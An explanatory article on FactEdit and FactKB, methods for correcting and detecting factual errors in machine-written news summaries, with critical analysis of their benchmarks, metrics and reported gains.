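# FactEdit and FactKB: Vidhisha Balachandran's work on correcting and detecting factual errors

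## How summaries misstate their sources, and how the errors are counted

FactEdit and FactKB address factual errors in machine-written summaries, mainly of news articles. FactEdit rewrites a finished summary to remove statements that the source article does not support, while FactKB scores how well the article supports a summary. Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022) introduced FactEdit in *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization via Post-Editing and Language Model Infilling*. FactKB followed in 2023, with Shangbin Feng as first author and Vidhisha Balachandran as second.

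Balachandran earned a master's degree and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Yulia Tsvetkov, a co-author of both papers. Microsoft Research's staff profile lists Balachandran as a senior researcher in the AI Frontiers group. Later papers there, such as *Tracing the Traces* by Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), are about reasoning in language models.

Both methods are for abstractive summaries, which a model writes in new words instead of copying sentences from the source. The new wording makes a summary more readable, but it can also introduce errors.

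### Faithful to the source, or true

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, illustrate the problem with a short text about vaccines. In that text, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the outbreak of 2014. Scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although clinical trials have started. Here are three bad summaries of it, slightly reworded:

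- The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019.
- The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. They say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year.
- China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine.

The first sentence has the wrong vaccine. In the second, every word could have come from the text, but "they" now seems to mean the FDA, when the forecast came from scientists. The third, about China starting trials, doesn't belong in a summary because China appears nowhere in the text, though the claim might well be true.

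A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it, whether or not the source is right. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) distinguish checking consistency, which compares a claim with one document, from checking facts, which compares it with all available knowledge. Research papers often use "factual" for both, which regularly causes confusion.

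Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, would accept unsupported content in a summary if it is true and makes the summary better. They discuss an article about the race for mayor of London that never gives the year of the election. One model added "2016", which was correct, and so did the journalist who wrote the human summary. But when trained annotators went through summaries of 500 articles for the study, they found that over 90% of the content models had added from outside the article was wrong. For the models of that time, then, checking a summary against its source mostly caught real mistakes, though it occasionally flagged a correct detail.

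### Two collections of news summaries

Most research on this problem, including FactEdit, relies on two datasets of news articles paired with human-written summaries. The summaries in CNN/Daily Mail are about three sentences long and stay close to the article's wording. XSum has 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary in much freer wording.

Each summary in the XSum dataset is the introductory sentence that a journalist wrote for the article. The dataset's makers removed that sentence and used it as the summary of the rest. Journalists often don't repeat everything in an opening sentence later in the article, so the "correct" summary often contains details that the remaining text lacks. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) cites an estimate that 75% of XSum's human-written summaries have this sort of problem. A model trained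 on such pairs learns to add details of its own.

Models trained on the two datasets therefore make different mistakes. Goyal and Durrett examined 100 XSum summaries by BART, a pretrained model then widely used, and found that 60% of the errors were invented content and the rest came from misreading the article. Models trained on CNN/Daily Mail rarely invented content. They typically erred when combining two sentences into one. In one summary, two boys from Delaware who were in hospital after a trip to the US Virgin Islands were described as being in critical condition "at" the islands.

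According to the FactEdit paper, about 70% of model-written summaries are faithful for CNN/Daily Mail and about 20% for XSum. These figures describe summarization models published up to about 2020, not current systems.

### FRANK: what people found in nine systems

More detailed counts come from FRANK, a benchmark that Pagnoni and colleagues built. They took 250 articles from each dataset and collected summaries from nine systems, five for CNN/Daily Mail and four for XSum. The paper reports 2,250 summaries, but the released benchmark has 2,246.

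Three crowd workers checked each summary sentence by sentence. Each first decided whether the article supported the sentence and, if it did not, picked the type of error from a list. Workers had to score above 85% on a qualification test, and the researchers kept testing them during the job with planted errors. When workers judged whether a sentence was supported, 91% of their answers matched the majority. The breakdown by error type is less reliable, because agreement with the majority was 73.9%, even among sentences that all three workers had marked as wrong.

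The list has seven types in three broad classes. The examples below all misstate the vaccine text.

| Class | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic frame (who did what to whom, when or where) | Relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| | Entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| | Circumstance | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Discourse (how statements connect) | Coreference | "They" with no clear person or group behind it. |
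| | Link | Scientists run the human trials, then sequence the virus's DNA. |
| Content verifiability | Out of article | China has already started trials. |
| | Grammar | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

A summary counted as wrong if most workers found an error in at least one of its sentences. By that standard, 43% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries were wrong. These error rates are higher than the 30% and 80% implied by the FactEdit paper, mainly because FRANK's averages include some weak older systems. The better systems come close to the FactEdit rates, with errors in 27% of BART's CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 83% of the best XSum system's summaries.

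The Pointer-Generator Network, an older model from 2017 that can copy words directly from the article, had errors in a surprisingly low 26% of its CNN/Daily Mail summaries, about the same as BART. The rate was low largely because the model copied, often whole sentences at a time. On XSum, where copying does not produce an acceptable summary, more than 96% of its outputs had errors. A model can have a low error rate simply because it rewords little, and this caveat applies to any method claimed to make summaries more faithful.

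The most common errors on CNN/Daily Mail were wrong entities and wrong references for pronouns such as "they". On XSum, the most common were out-of-article content and wrong entities. XSum had no discourse errors because its summaries are only one sentence long. On CNN/Daily Mail, pretraining helped most with semantic frame errors, so discourse errors made up a larger share of BART's remaining errors.

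### Automatic scores

Having three people read every summary is too slow for everyday research, so developers use automatic scores. The standard one is ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization* (2020) describes the three usual versions: ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

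ROUGE fails to catch factual errors because it measures word overlap with a reference summary. Suppose the reference is "The FDA approved the first vaccine for Ebola in 2019" and a model writes 2014 instead. Nine of the ten words match, so the ROUGE-1 score is 90%, and the wrong year lowers the score no more than a harmless synonym would. ROUGE also doesn't compare the summary with the article. In Maynez and colleagues' London example, one system produced a summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had won the election. No such man exists, and the article was about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination. The summary's ROUGE-1 score was 45.7, well above that system's average of 30. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) makes the broader criticism that the usual evaluation did not check consistency with the source. It reports a manual check of 200 summaries, which found errors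 in 60.

FactCC, the classifier that Kryściński and colleagues built, takes in the whole article and one sentence of the summary, and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent with the article. To rate a summarization system, researchers can report the percentage of its summary sentences that FactCC labels consistent, as in *Noisy Self-Knowledge Distillation for Text Summarization* (2020).

DAE, short for dependency arc entailment, checks smaller pieces of a summary. In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) parse the summary into grammatical links between pairs of words, such as a verb and its subject. A classifier then estimates whether the source supports each link separately. In one example, the link between "seven" and "games" passes because there were seven games, but the link between "arrested" and "games" fails because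 the games were not arrested. A sentence's score is the average over its links. Their 2021 paper applied a stricter rule, under which one unsupported link makes the whole summary unfaithful. The FactEdit paper uses a variant called Ent-DAE and cites the 2021 paper for it.

One common way to test such a classifier is to measure its accuracy against human labels, but plain accuracy is misleading when most summaries fall on one side. On FRANK's XSum summaries, a program that labelled everything unfaithful would be right 92% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones. That program would get 0% on the first group and 100% on the second, for a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. FactCC reached 74% on its developers' own test set of 503 hand-labelled sentences. On the CNN/Daily Mail part of FRANK,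 Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, measured 66% for FactCC and 67% for DAE.

The other test is correlation with human judgement: do summaries that people rate as more faithful also get higher automatic scores? A correlation of 1 means that the two move together perfectly, and 0 means no relationship. Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves, while Spearman correlation compares only the rankings. Pagnoni and colleagues added a precaution here. XSum systems tend to get low marks from both people and classifiers, so a classifier that could merely tell the two datasets apart would seem to agree with people. They therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the effect of the dataset and of the system that wrote the summary. The Pearson figures were low:

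| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| DAE | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

BERTScore is a general-purpose measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, used here to compare the summary with the article. Although it wasn't designed to find factual errors, it did about as well as FactCC on CNN/Daily Mail and better on XSum. Even FactCC's correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in human ratings that remained after the adjustment. The two classifiers also differed in which errors they detected well. FactCC was the best of all the scores at detecting semantic frame errors but nearly useless on discourse errors, where DAE did best.

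A classifier can look very poor when measured by correlation and quite good when measured by balanced accuracy, so citing only one of them can mislead. On XSum, Lee and colleagues found that FactCC had a correlation of just 0.07 but a balanced accuracy of 77%.

### Why researchers made errors by rule

Training a model to find errors requires many examples of faithful and unfaithful summaries. Training one to repair errors also requires a corrected version of each unfaithful summary. No suitable collection of such pairs existed when Balachandran and colleagues began work on FactEdit, and even labels marking summaries as faithful or unfaithful were hard to get. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowdsourcing the labels, found that the workers disagreed too much, and labelled their test sentences themselves.

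For training data they used synthetic errors, which are mistakes put into correct text on purpose. A program took sentences from news articles and altered them by fixed rules. It swapped a name for another name in the same article, swapped one number for another, changed "his" to "your", or inserted a "not". They made correct examples by machine-translating other sentences into a second language and back, which changed the wording but kept the meaning. This method takes very little effort and can produce as many examples as needed.

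The same method can produce training pairs for correcting errors. In 2020 Cao and colleagues used rules of this kind to corrupt human-written summaries, then trained a model to restore the originals. Nobody has to write corrections, because the original summaries serve that purpose. This assumes that the originals are faithful to their sources, which is often not true in XSum.

A bigger problem is that errors generated by rules differ from the ones summarization models make. One of the altered sentences in the FactCC paper refers to "Charlton coach Bordeaux", where a city has replaced the coach's name. A classifier could learn to reject that without looking at the article. When Goyal and Durrett compared rule-generated errors with real ones, the mix of error types differed in both datasets, and classifiers trained on the artificial errors did poorly on real model output.

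An experiment in their 2020 paper shows how this kind of training can go wrong. They trained one version of DAE on sentences in which a program had swapped words at random. It correctly classified about 98.5% of the grammatical links in new sentences of the same kind, but only about 29.6% in sentences changed only by a correct synonym or similar small rewording. Every link in that second set was correct, so the classifier rejected about seven in ten of them. It had apparently learned to treat any unfamiliar word as an error, which is a serious defect in a tool for checking summaries that are meant to use new words.

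Rule-made errors also seemed likely to become less useful over time. On CNN/Daily Mail, Pagnoni and colleagues found that FactCC and DAE matched human judgments better on summaries from older systems than on those from pretrained ones, and concluded that the artificial errors were more like the older systems' mistakes. FactEdit still damages correct summaries and trains a model to restore them, but it generates the errors with a language model instead of rules.

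## FactEdit: training a model to repair false summaries

FactEdit uses two language models. The first inserts plausible errors into human-written summaries, and the second learns from these examples to correct errors. After training, FactEdit needs only the second model, which can edit the output of any summarization system.

FactEdit is easy to confuse with FactEditor, an unrelated system that revises a draft to match a given list of facts. Iso, Qiao and Li introduced FactEditor in *Fact-based Text Editing* (2020), and its public code is called "factedit".

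### Writing plausible errors

The first model, called an infilling model, fills a blank in a sentence. To train it, Balachandran and colleagues took the first five sentences of each news article and used an extraction program to find the subject, relation (usually a verb) and object in each sentence. They blanked out one of these phrases at a time and trained BART-base, a small version of BART, to supply the missing phrase from the rest of the article. They left out the human-written summaries so that the model could not memorise phrases from them.

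They then gave the model the article and a sentence from its human-written summary, with one phrase blanked out. The model produced a list of guesses for the missing phrase, ranked by probability. They expected the top guesses to be mostly correct, and guesses further down to be the right kind of phrase but factually wrong. They used the guesses ranked 5 to 15 as errors. In a hand check of 500 examples, over 90% of these replacements were false.

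In the talk slides *Generalizable Factual Error Correction in Model Generated Summaries*, Balachandran (2023) gives the example of an article about a Covid-19 vaccine that mentions the Ebola vaccine for comparison.

1. The correct summary is "Vaccine for Covid-19 is unlikely to be ready this year." Its subject is "vaccine for Covid-19", its relation is "is", and the rest is its object.
2. The program blanks out "Covid-19".
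3. The infilling model reads the article and offers Covid-19, Coronavirus, Ebola and Polio, in that order.
4. The program puts "Ebola" in the blank, which makes the sentence false.
5. The second model receives the false sentence with the article and learns to write the original sentence.

For simplicity, the slides show only four guesses. The top guesses are unsuitable because they can be correct, as with "Coronavirus", which is just another name for the right answer. A rule that swaps names could also have produced the Ebola error, but the infilling model can change other parts of a sentence too. In another example from the slides, the vaccine "is being prepared for this year", and in a third, phase 3 trials come after production instead of before it.

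### Training the corrector

The second model, the corrector, is also a BART-base. It corrects one sentence at a time, using that sentence, the whole summary, and relevant passages from the article as input. The rest of the summary helps with errors such as a wrong pronoun. The passages consist of the three article sentences that share the most words with the summary sentence, plus two sentences on either side of each.

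The infilling model produced about 1.23 million false examples for CNN/Daily Mail and 724,000 for XSum. The researchers left another 20% of the data unchanged to teach the corrector not to edit correct text.

That 20% may be too low. Most model-written CNN/Daily Mail summaries are faithful, so errors were far more common in the corrector's training data than they would be in use. Based on the hand check, up to 10% of the "errors" may also be acceptable, so as many as 120,000 CNN/Daily Mail examples could train the corrector to change correct text.

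### A small gain on BART's summaries

Balachandran and her colleagues compared FactEdit with the corrector that Cao, Dong and colleagues introduced in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (2020). To create that corrector's training data, Cao and Dong's team used rules to swap names, numbers, dates and pronouns in only 30% of the summaries, matching the error rate in real ones. The corrector restored 62% of the artificially damaged summaries exactly, but it repaired only 11 of 62 unfaithful summaries from real systems and introduced errors into 5 of 441 faithful ones.

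Balachandran and colleagues retrained this corrector on BART-base. Both correctors then edited the summaries that another BART-base model had generated for the full test sets. In a separate run, FactEdit edited only the summaries that FactCC had labeled unfaithful. The table gives the percentage of summaries that each classifier labeled faithful.

| | CNN/Daily Mail: FactCC | CNN/Daily Mail: Ent-DAE | XSum: FactCC | XSum: Ent-DAE |
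|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, unedited | 75.78 | 74.85 | 21.93 | 20.03 |
| Rule-trained corrector | 49.98 | 74.83 | 7.01 | 20.03 |
| FactEdit | 75.49 | 75.71 | 23.91 | 20.13 |
| FactEdit with FactCC filter | 76.03 | 75.36 | 23.91 | 20.13 |

FactEdit scores far higher on FactCC than the rule-trained corrector, but its edited summaries score barely better than the unedited ones. The largest gain over unedited BART summaries is about 2 points, and the Ent-DAE gain on XSum is 0.1.

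Some of these differences may be noise. The FactCC score on XSum fell by 1 point when the researchers removed the whole summary from the corrector's input, even though XSum summaries are only one sentence long and the corrector had therefore lost no information.

The large margin over the rule-trained corrector is also doubtful. In the original study, that corrector changed only 58 of 503 summaries, which is too few to lower a score by 26 points. In *Improving Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization via Data Distillation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) built their own version, which lowered the FactCC score of BART's CNN/Daily Mail summaries by only 5 points. The version compared with FactEdit therefore seems to have been unusually weak.

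### The FRANK test and the abstract's 11 and 31 points

The abstract of the FactEdit paper reports much larger gains, of about 11 points on CNN/Daily Mail and 31 on XSum. These come from a second test, on summaries by the nine systems in FRANK. Here are the Ent-DAE scores:

| Dataset | System | Unedited | FactEdit | FactEdit with filter | Change with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | BART | 72.57 | 78.86 | 81.71 | +9.14 |
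| | BertSum | 82.29 | 79.43 | 82.86 | +0.57 |
| | Bottom-Up | 70.28 | 76.00 | 80.00 | +9.72 |
| | Seq2Seq | 29.71 | 48.00 | 54.29 | +24.58 |
| | Pointer-generator | 93.14 | 90.29 | 90.86 | −2.28 |
| XSum | BertS2S | 5.71 | 40.00 | 40.00 | +34.29 |
| | TConvS2S | 4.00 | 29.14 | 29.14 | +25.14 |
| | Pointer-generator | 0.57 | 32.00 | 32.00 | +31.43 |
| | TranS2S | 2.86 | 36.00 | 36.00 | +33.14 |

The 11-point figure is the average gain for the first four CNN/Daily Mail systems ((9.14 + 0.57 + 9.72 + 24.58) / 4 = 11.0). It leaves out the pointer-generator, whose summaries got worse. With all five systems, the average gain is 8.3 points, and without the filter it is 4.9. More than half of the total gain comes from Seq2Seq, by far the weakest system on this metric.

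The FactCC results on CNN/Daily Mail depend even more on the filter. The average score rose by 3.8 points with the filter but fell by about 2 points without it, when four of the five systems got worse. The paper reports a gain of 5.3 points, which is the average if the pointer-generator is left out.

But FactCC is used here both to filter summaries for editing and to score the results. FactEdit edits only the summaries FactCC has rejected, so the FactCC score should hardly be able to fall, and a rise means little. The pointer-generator's score still fell by 2.3 points, which the paper does not explain. The Ent-DAE results are better evidence for the filter, because Ent-DAE is not used to choose which summaries to edit.

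On XSum, the average of 31 points covers all four systems, none of which is BART. Ent-DAE accepted less than 6% of each system's summaries before editing.

### Why the two tests differ

The difference is partly due to the older systems being weaker. Their summaries contained more errors to fix, and the corrector is built on a stronger model than most of those systems. In the main test, the corrector and the summarizer were both BART-base models.

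This can't be the whole explanation, because FRANK also includes BART summaries for CNN/Daily Mail. Without the filter, FactEdit raised their Ent-DAE score by 6.3 points, compared with 0.9 in the main test. The FRANK sample is much smaller, which may account for some of the difference. The percentages in the table are all consistent with a sample of 175 summaries per system, so 6.3 points would be 11 summaries.

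Balachandran and colleagues argue that the corrector's gains come from correcting facts, not from a stronger model replacing weak summaries with its own. They say that ROUGE did not change for the weakest systems, as it would have if the corrector were rewriting their summaries.

The argument is somewhat convincing for XSum, where ROUGE-L moved by no more than 0.12 points for any system. The pointer-generator's score stayed at about 23, while BART's own summaries score 27, so new summaries from a BART model would probably have raised it. The argument fails for CNN/Daily Mail, where ROUGE-L dropped by 2.4 to 4.8 points for all five systems. On both datasets, ROUGE-L compares the edited summary with the reference summary, so it doesn't measure how much of the unedited summary survived.

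In *Reference Matters*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2023) object to testing correctors this way, because a corrector can raise the classifier's score by writing a different summary instead of fixing the errors in the original. They had students correct 1,666 unfaithful dialogue summaries by hand, with as few changes as possible. FactCC and DAE gave the corrected summaries almost the same average scores as the originals. The classifiers may do better on news than on these everyday conversations, but their correlation with human judgement was also weak on FRANK's XSum news summaries, where Lee and colleagues measured 0.24 for DAE and less for FactCC.

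Li and colleagues got mixed results when they retested FactEdit while developing a rival corrector. On FRANK's XSum summaries, the FactCC score rose from 22.2 to 28.0, but the DAE score slipped from 37.9 to 37.3. They used the original DAE instead of Ent-DAE, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a 31-point gain on Ent-DAE is hard to reconcile with a small loss on DAE. They also had FactEdit edit CNN/Daily Mail summaries by BART-Large, a stronger model than BART-base, and all five faithfulness scores fell. The large gains in the abstract therefore depend heavily on which systems' summaries FactEdit edits and which classifier scores them.

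### Invented content and a change of dataset

Balachandran and colleagues also broke down results by type of error, using BART's summaries for CNN/Daily Mail and BertS2S's for XSum. The share that Ent-DAE accepted rose by these amounts:

| Error class | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic frame | about 8 points | about 13 points |
| Discourse | about 5 points | about 5 points |
| Content verifiability | about 8 points | about 2 points |

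These gains are probably over the rule-trained corrector, since gains over unedited summaries would not fit the 34-point rise for BertS2S. The discourse figure for XSum is puzzling, because FRANK's annotators found no discourse errors there.

The weakest result is for content verifiability in XSum, a class that consists mostly of invented content. Fabbri, Choubey and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Factual Consistency in Summarization with Compression-Based Post-Editing*, explain that such errors are hard to repair because the article often contains nothing suitable to replace them with. In one of their examples, a summary says that oil stood at $28 a barrel for much of 2015, but the article gives only a closing price of $37.60. One corrector substituted $37.60, which made a different unsupported claim. Their own model, CompEdit, learned to delete such details and wrote only that oil prices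 languished for much of the year.

FactEdit's training examples mostly teach it to replace one phrase with another. Because XSum's human-written summaries are often unfaithful, the corrector also sometimes learns to insert content the article doesn't support. Fabbri and colleagues showed how much unfaithful training summaries can affect a different corrector, which fills in blanked-out names and numbers. In BART's unedited XSum summaries, 61.6% of names and numbers also appeared in the article. Editing with a version trained on all of XSum raised this to 62.0%, while a version trained only on summaries whose names and numbers all appeared in the article raised it to 74.3%.

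The FactEdit researchers also used the corrector trained on CNN/Daily Mail to edit summaries from the four XSum systems. It raised Ent-DAE by 18 points on average, a little over half the gain from the corrector trained on XSum. FactCC rose by 10 to 13 points for three systems and stayed the same for TranS2S. By these scores, the corrector carries over to much shorter summaries. The researchers credit training data that is independent of the style of the reference summaries. This is true of the infilling model's training data, but the corrector was trained to write CNN/Daily Mail reference summaries.

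### What human readers found

In the paper's human study, two people rated 20 XSum summaries by BertS2S after each corrector had edited them. On a scale of 1 to 5, FactEdit scored 3.33 for factuality and 4.75 for fluency, while the rule-trained corrector scored 3.10 and 4.58. With so few summaries, a difference of 0.23 in factuality is weak evidence that FactEdit corrects errors better. The raters did not score the unedited summaries, so the study can't show whether FactEdit improved them.

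A later evaluation by Li and colleagues is more favourable. Two master's students examined corrections of 100 XSum summaries from FRANK and judged that FactEdit had fixed every error in 17% of cases and some errors in another 31%. The figures for the rule-trained corrector were 5% and 3%. The BART version of Li and colleagues' own system did better than FactEdit, with 26% and 41%, but FactEdit was clearly ahead of the other older correctors.

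On dialogue summaries, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found that rule-made errors generally produced better correctors than errors from the infilling model. They trained several models on each kind of synthetic error and compared the models' edits with corrections written by people. The infilling model's errors sometimes worked better for wrong verbs, which the rules never altered. The original infilling model was trained on news, but retraining it on dialogue summaries made little difference.

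### Two showcase corrections and the stated limits

The FactEdit paper by Balachandran and colleagues prints two corrections in full. The first summary is about a dolphin that died off the coast of Spain after tourists crowded round to touch and photograph it. It ends with the claim that 774,000 people had visited the animal, which appears nowhere in the printed article. FactEdit correctly deletes that sentence and leaves the rest unchanged.

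The other example is about football. The unedited summary credits the story to two named radio reporters whom the article never mentions. FactEdit replaces them with BBC Wales Sport, which is correct but repeats a credit already in the summary.

But the edited summary still describes Justin Edinburgh as the manager of Newport County and Luke Byrne as a Gillingham player. The article implies that Edinburgh managed Gillingham and Byrne played for Newport. It says that "the Gills", Gillingham's nickname, asked about Byrne, and that Edinburgh dropped the pursuit out of respect for an old club, evidently Newport, which he had managed from 2011 to 2015. The summary also still says that talks ended in stalemate on Tuesday night, which the printed text does not support. The researchers present the edit as a successful replacement of wrong names and do not mention the remaining errors.

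FactEdit has no separate step for detecting errors, and it often rewrites summaries that were already correct. Balachandran and colleagues therefore recommend filtering the summaries first for datasets such as CNN/Daily Mail. The corrector can also introduce new errors, so they advise checking its output with a factuality classifier before relying on it.

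## FactKB: training a model to score summaries

FactKB scores a summary from 0 to 1 on how well the article supports it. "KB" stands for knowledge base, a store of facts in the form entity, relation, entity. In *FactKB*, Feng, Balachandran and colleagues (2023) used a knowledge base only for extra training of a language model before they trained it to judge summaries. The finished model looks nothing up when it scores a summary, and in the public code (2023) it takes only the summary and the article as input.

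One of the paper's examples is an article about an elephant at Rabat Zoo that threw a stone and killed a girl. In a machine-written summary, the stone hits the elephant, and the zoo is in western France. FactCC gave this summary a score of 1.00 and DAE gave it 0.93, while FactKB gave it 0.004. The researchers picked examples on which FactKB did well, but this one shows how background knowledge might help. The printed article never names the country, so training on the fact that Rabat is in Morocco could also help a model reject "western France". Feng and colleagues expected training on such facts to help mainly with semantic frame errors, which include wrong entities and relations.

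### Turning facts into practice text

The facts come from YAGO, an encyclopedic knowledge base. A program writes them out as text and hides some of the words, and the model learns to fill them in. The researchers tried three ways of writing the facts, and each produced a separate version of FactKB. In the formulas below, n(x) is the text name of an entity or relation x.

**Entity wiki** puts together all the facts one step away from an entity e. If these are (e, r₁, e₁) to (e, rₘ, eₘ), the text is:

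d = n(e) n(r₁) n(e₁) | n(e) n(r₂) n(e₂) | … | n(e) n(rₘ) n(eₘ)

For Hillary Clinton, the training text could read "Hillary Clinton born in Chicago | Hillary Clinton married to Bill Clinton | Hillary Clinton party affiliation Democratic Party". The program hides each entity and relation with a probability of 15%. If it hides "Chicago", the model has to predict the birthplace from the other facts.

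**Evidence extraction** takes one random fact (e, r, e′), always hides e′, and adds W(e), the first paragraph of the Wikipedia article on e:

d = n(e) n(r) ___ W(e)

In the paper's example, "Hillary Clinton party affiliation ___" comes before a paragraph that mentions the Democratic Party. This method is the closest of the three to the real task, because the model can find the answer in a passage. But the paper describes no check that the paragraph contains the answer, and when the answer is missing, the model can only memorise the fact.

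**Knowledge walk** starts at a random entity e₀, moves to a random neighbour, and repeats this until it has a chain of five facts:

d = n(e₀) n(r₁) n(e₁) n(r₂) n(e₂) … n(r₅) n(e₅)

One such chain is "Hillary Clinton married to Bill Clinton born in Hope located in Arkansas located in United States has capital Washington, D.C." The program again hides entities and relations at random, to prepare the model for claims that combine several facts.

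The resulting texts are small for language model training, at 5.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for entity wiki, 12.2 million for evidence extraction and 2.7 million for knowledge walk. The researchers started from RoBERTa-base, a general language model, and trained it on five passes through one of the texts, which took about an hour and a half on their computing cluster.

### Learning to judge summaries

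In the second stage, the model trains on FactCollect, a set of 9,567 pairs of news articles and summaries, each labeled by humans as factual or non-factual. Ribeiro and colleagues assembled it in 2022 from four earlier collections, including FRANK. The two labels are about equally common. FactKB trains on 8,667 of the pairs, and 600 are for testing. It takes the summary followed by the article as input and predicts a label. The summary's score is the probability the model assigns to "factual".

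RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens at a time, and the public code cuts off any text beyond that limit. Many news articles are longer, so FactKB may mark a correct statement as wrong because the passage that supports it was cut.

### Results on news

Feng and colleagues compared FactKB with plain RoBERTa, which had the second stage of training but not the first, and with earlier classifiers. The strongest rival was FactGraph, which turns the summary and the article into graphs of their meaning and analyses these together with the text. SummaC reuses models built to decide whether one sentence follows from another. FactCC+ is FactCC with added training on human labels. These are the balanced accuracies on FactCollect:

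| | All | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RoBERTa | 76.1 | 62.5 | 62.1 |
| FactCC+ | 83.9 | 68.0 | 58.3 |
| SummaC | 86.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |
| FactGraph (best version) | 87.6 | 76.0 | 69.9 |
| FactKB, entity wiki | 89.3 | 77.3 | 77.3 |
| FactKB, evidence extraction | 89.4 | 77.7 | 76.8 |
| FactKB, knowledge walk | 89.1 | 78.3 | 76.4 |

The entity wiki version leads FactGraph by 1.7 points overall, or about ten of the 600 test summaries. The paper reports this lead as statistically significant, but the significance test appears to compare repeated training runs, which would not account for luck in which 600 summaries were in the test set. The lead on XSum is more convincing, at more than 5 points over SummaC.

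The overall score of 89.3 also overstates FactKB's performance. On each dataset alone, it scores only about 77. The combined score can be higher because a classifier also gains from telling the two datasets apart. A classifier that labelled every CNN/Daily Mail summary faithful and every XSum summary unfaithful would score 50 on each dataset but far more on the two combined, because their error rates differ so much. The rival classifiers' overall scores benefit in the same way, so the ranking may still be right.

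The researchers also measured correlation with human judgement on FRANK, after removing FRANK's summaries from the training data.

| | Both: Pearson | Both: Spearman | CNN/Daily Mail: Pearson | CNN/Daily Mail: Spearman | XSum: Pearson | XSum: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RoBERTa | .35 | .41 | .43 | .31 | .23 | .15 |
| FactGraph | .35 | .42 | .45 | .34 | .30 | .49 |
| FactKB, entity wiki | .46 | .52 | .57 | .49 | .29 | .39 |
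| FactKB, knowledge walk | .47 | .52 | .57 | .45 | .35 | .36 |

This is a clearer improvement. FactKB leads on every measure except the Spearman correlation on XSum, where FactGraph is well ahead. Even so, a Pearson correlation of .47 accounts for only about 22% of the variation in human ratings, compared with 12% for FactGraph. By type of error, FactKB's advantage was largest on semantic frame errors, as the researchers had expected. On the other types, it was slightly better than its rivals or about equal.

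### How far it generalizes

The paper's title calls FactKB "generalizable". To test this, Feng and colleagues applied it without further training to three sets of scientific claims:

- CovidFact has claims from a Reddit forum about COVID-19, with evidence from scientific papers and Google search results.
- HealthVer has health claims, with evidence from a collection of coronavirus research.
- SciFact has claims based on sentences that cite a biomedical paper, with that paper's abstract as evidence.

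| Balanced accuracy | CovidFact | HealthVer | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 52.7 | 46.8 | 49.0 |
| Plain RoBERTa | 59.0 | 55.0 | 58.1 |
| Best earlier classifier | 57.6 | 57.3 | 61.0 |
| Best version of FactKB | 64.8 | 60.1 | 63.1 |

FactKB came first on all three, and the entity wiki version alone would have too. But guessing scores 50, and FactKB's scores of 60 to 65 mean it still gets more than a third of cases wrong, averaged over the two labels, which is far too unreliable for checking medical text. On SciFact, its lead over FactGraph amounts to four or five of the 209 test claims. It would be fair to call FactKB more generalizable than its rivals.

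The tests are also hard to interpret because they differ from summarization. None of the three contains machine-written summaries. Feng and colleagues left out the HealthVer and SciFact claims labelled "not enough information", because FactKB has only two labels. Those claims resemble the invented content so common in XSum summaries. FactKB did poorly on these two sets even though it only had to tell supported claims from contradicted ones.

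### Do the facts matter?

On FactCollect, FactKB scores 13 points higher than plain RoBERTa, and the only difference the paper states between them is FactKB's additional training on facts. Yet several of the paper's results suggest that the improvement does not come from added world knowledge.

Combining all three kinds of practice text did not help. The combined version scored 89.0 overall and did slightly worse on each dataset than any of the three separate versions. Practice texts with 10,000 and 100,000 examples both worked well, but much larger ones made the results worse, perhaps because the model began to forget what it had learned earlier.

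The choice of knowledge base made surprisingly little difference. The researchers repeated the training with five others, and for the knowledge walk version the scores on news, apparently with RoBERTa, were:

| Knowledge base | Content | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| YAGO | Encyclopedic | 89.1 |
| UMLS | Medical | 88.4 |
| Wikidata | Encyclopedic | 87.8 |
| ConceptNet | Common sense | 87.4 |
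| Atomic | Common sense | 87.4 |
| KGAP | Political | 86.6 |

The model trained on UMLS scored within a point of the one trained on YAGO, even though medical terminology is of little use for checking a story about football or a local council. With another language model, apparently DeBERTa, UMLS did better than YAGO, at 89.2 against 87.7. Perhaps the model mostly learns to pay attention to names and relations, whatever the facts are, or it may benefit from almost any extra training.

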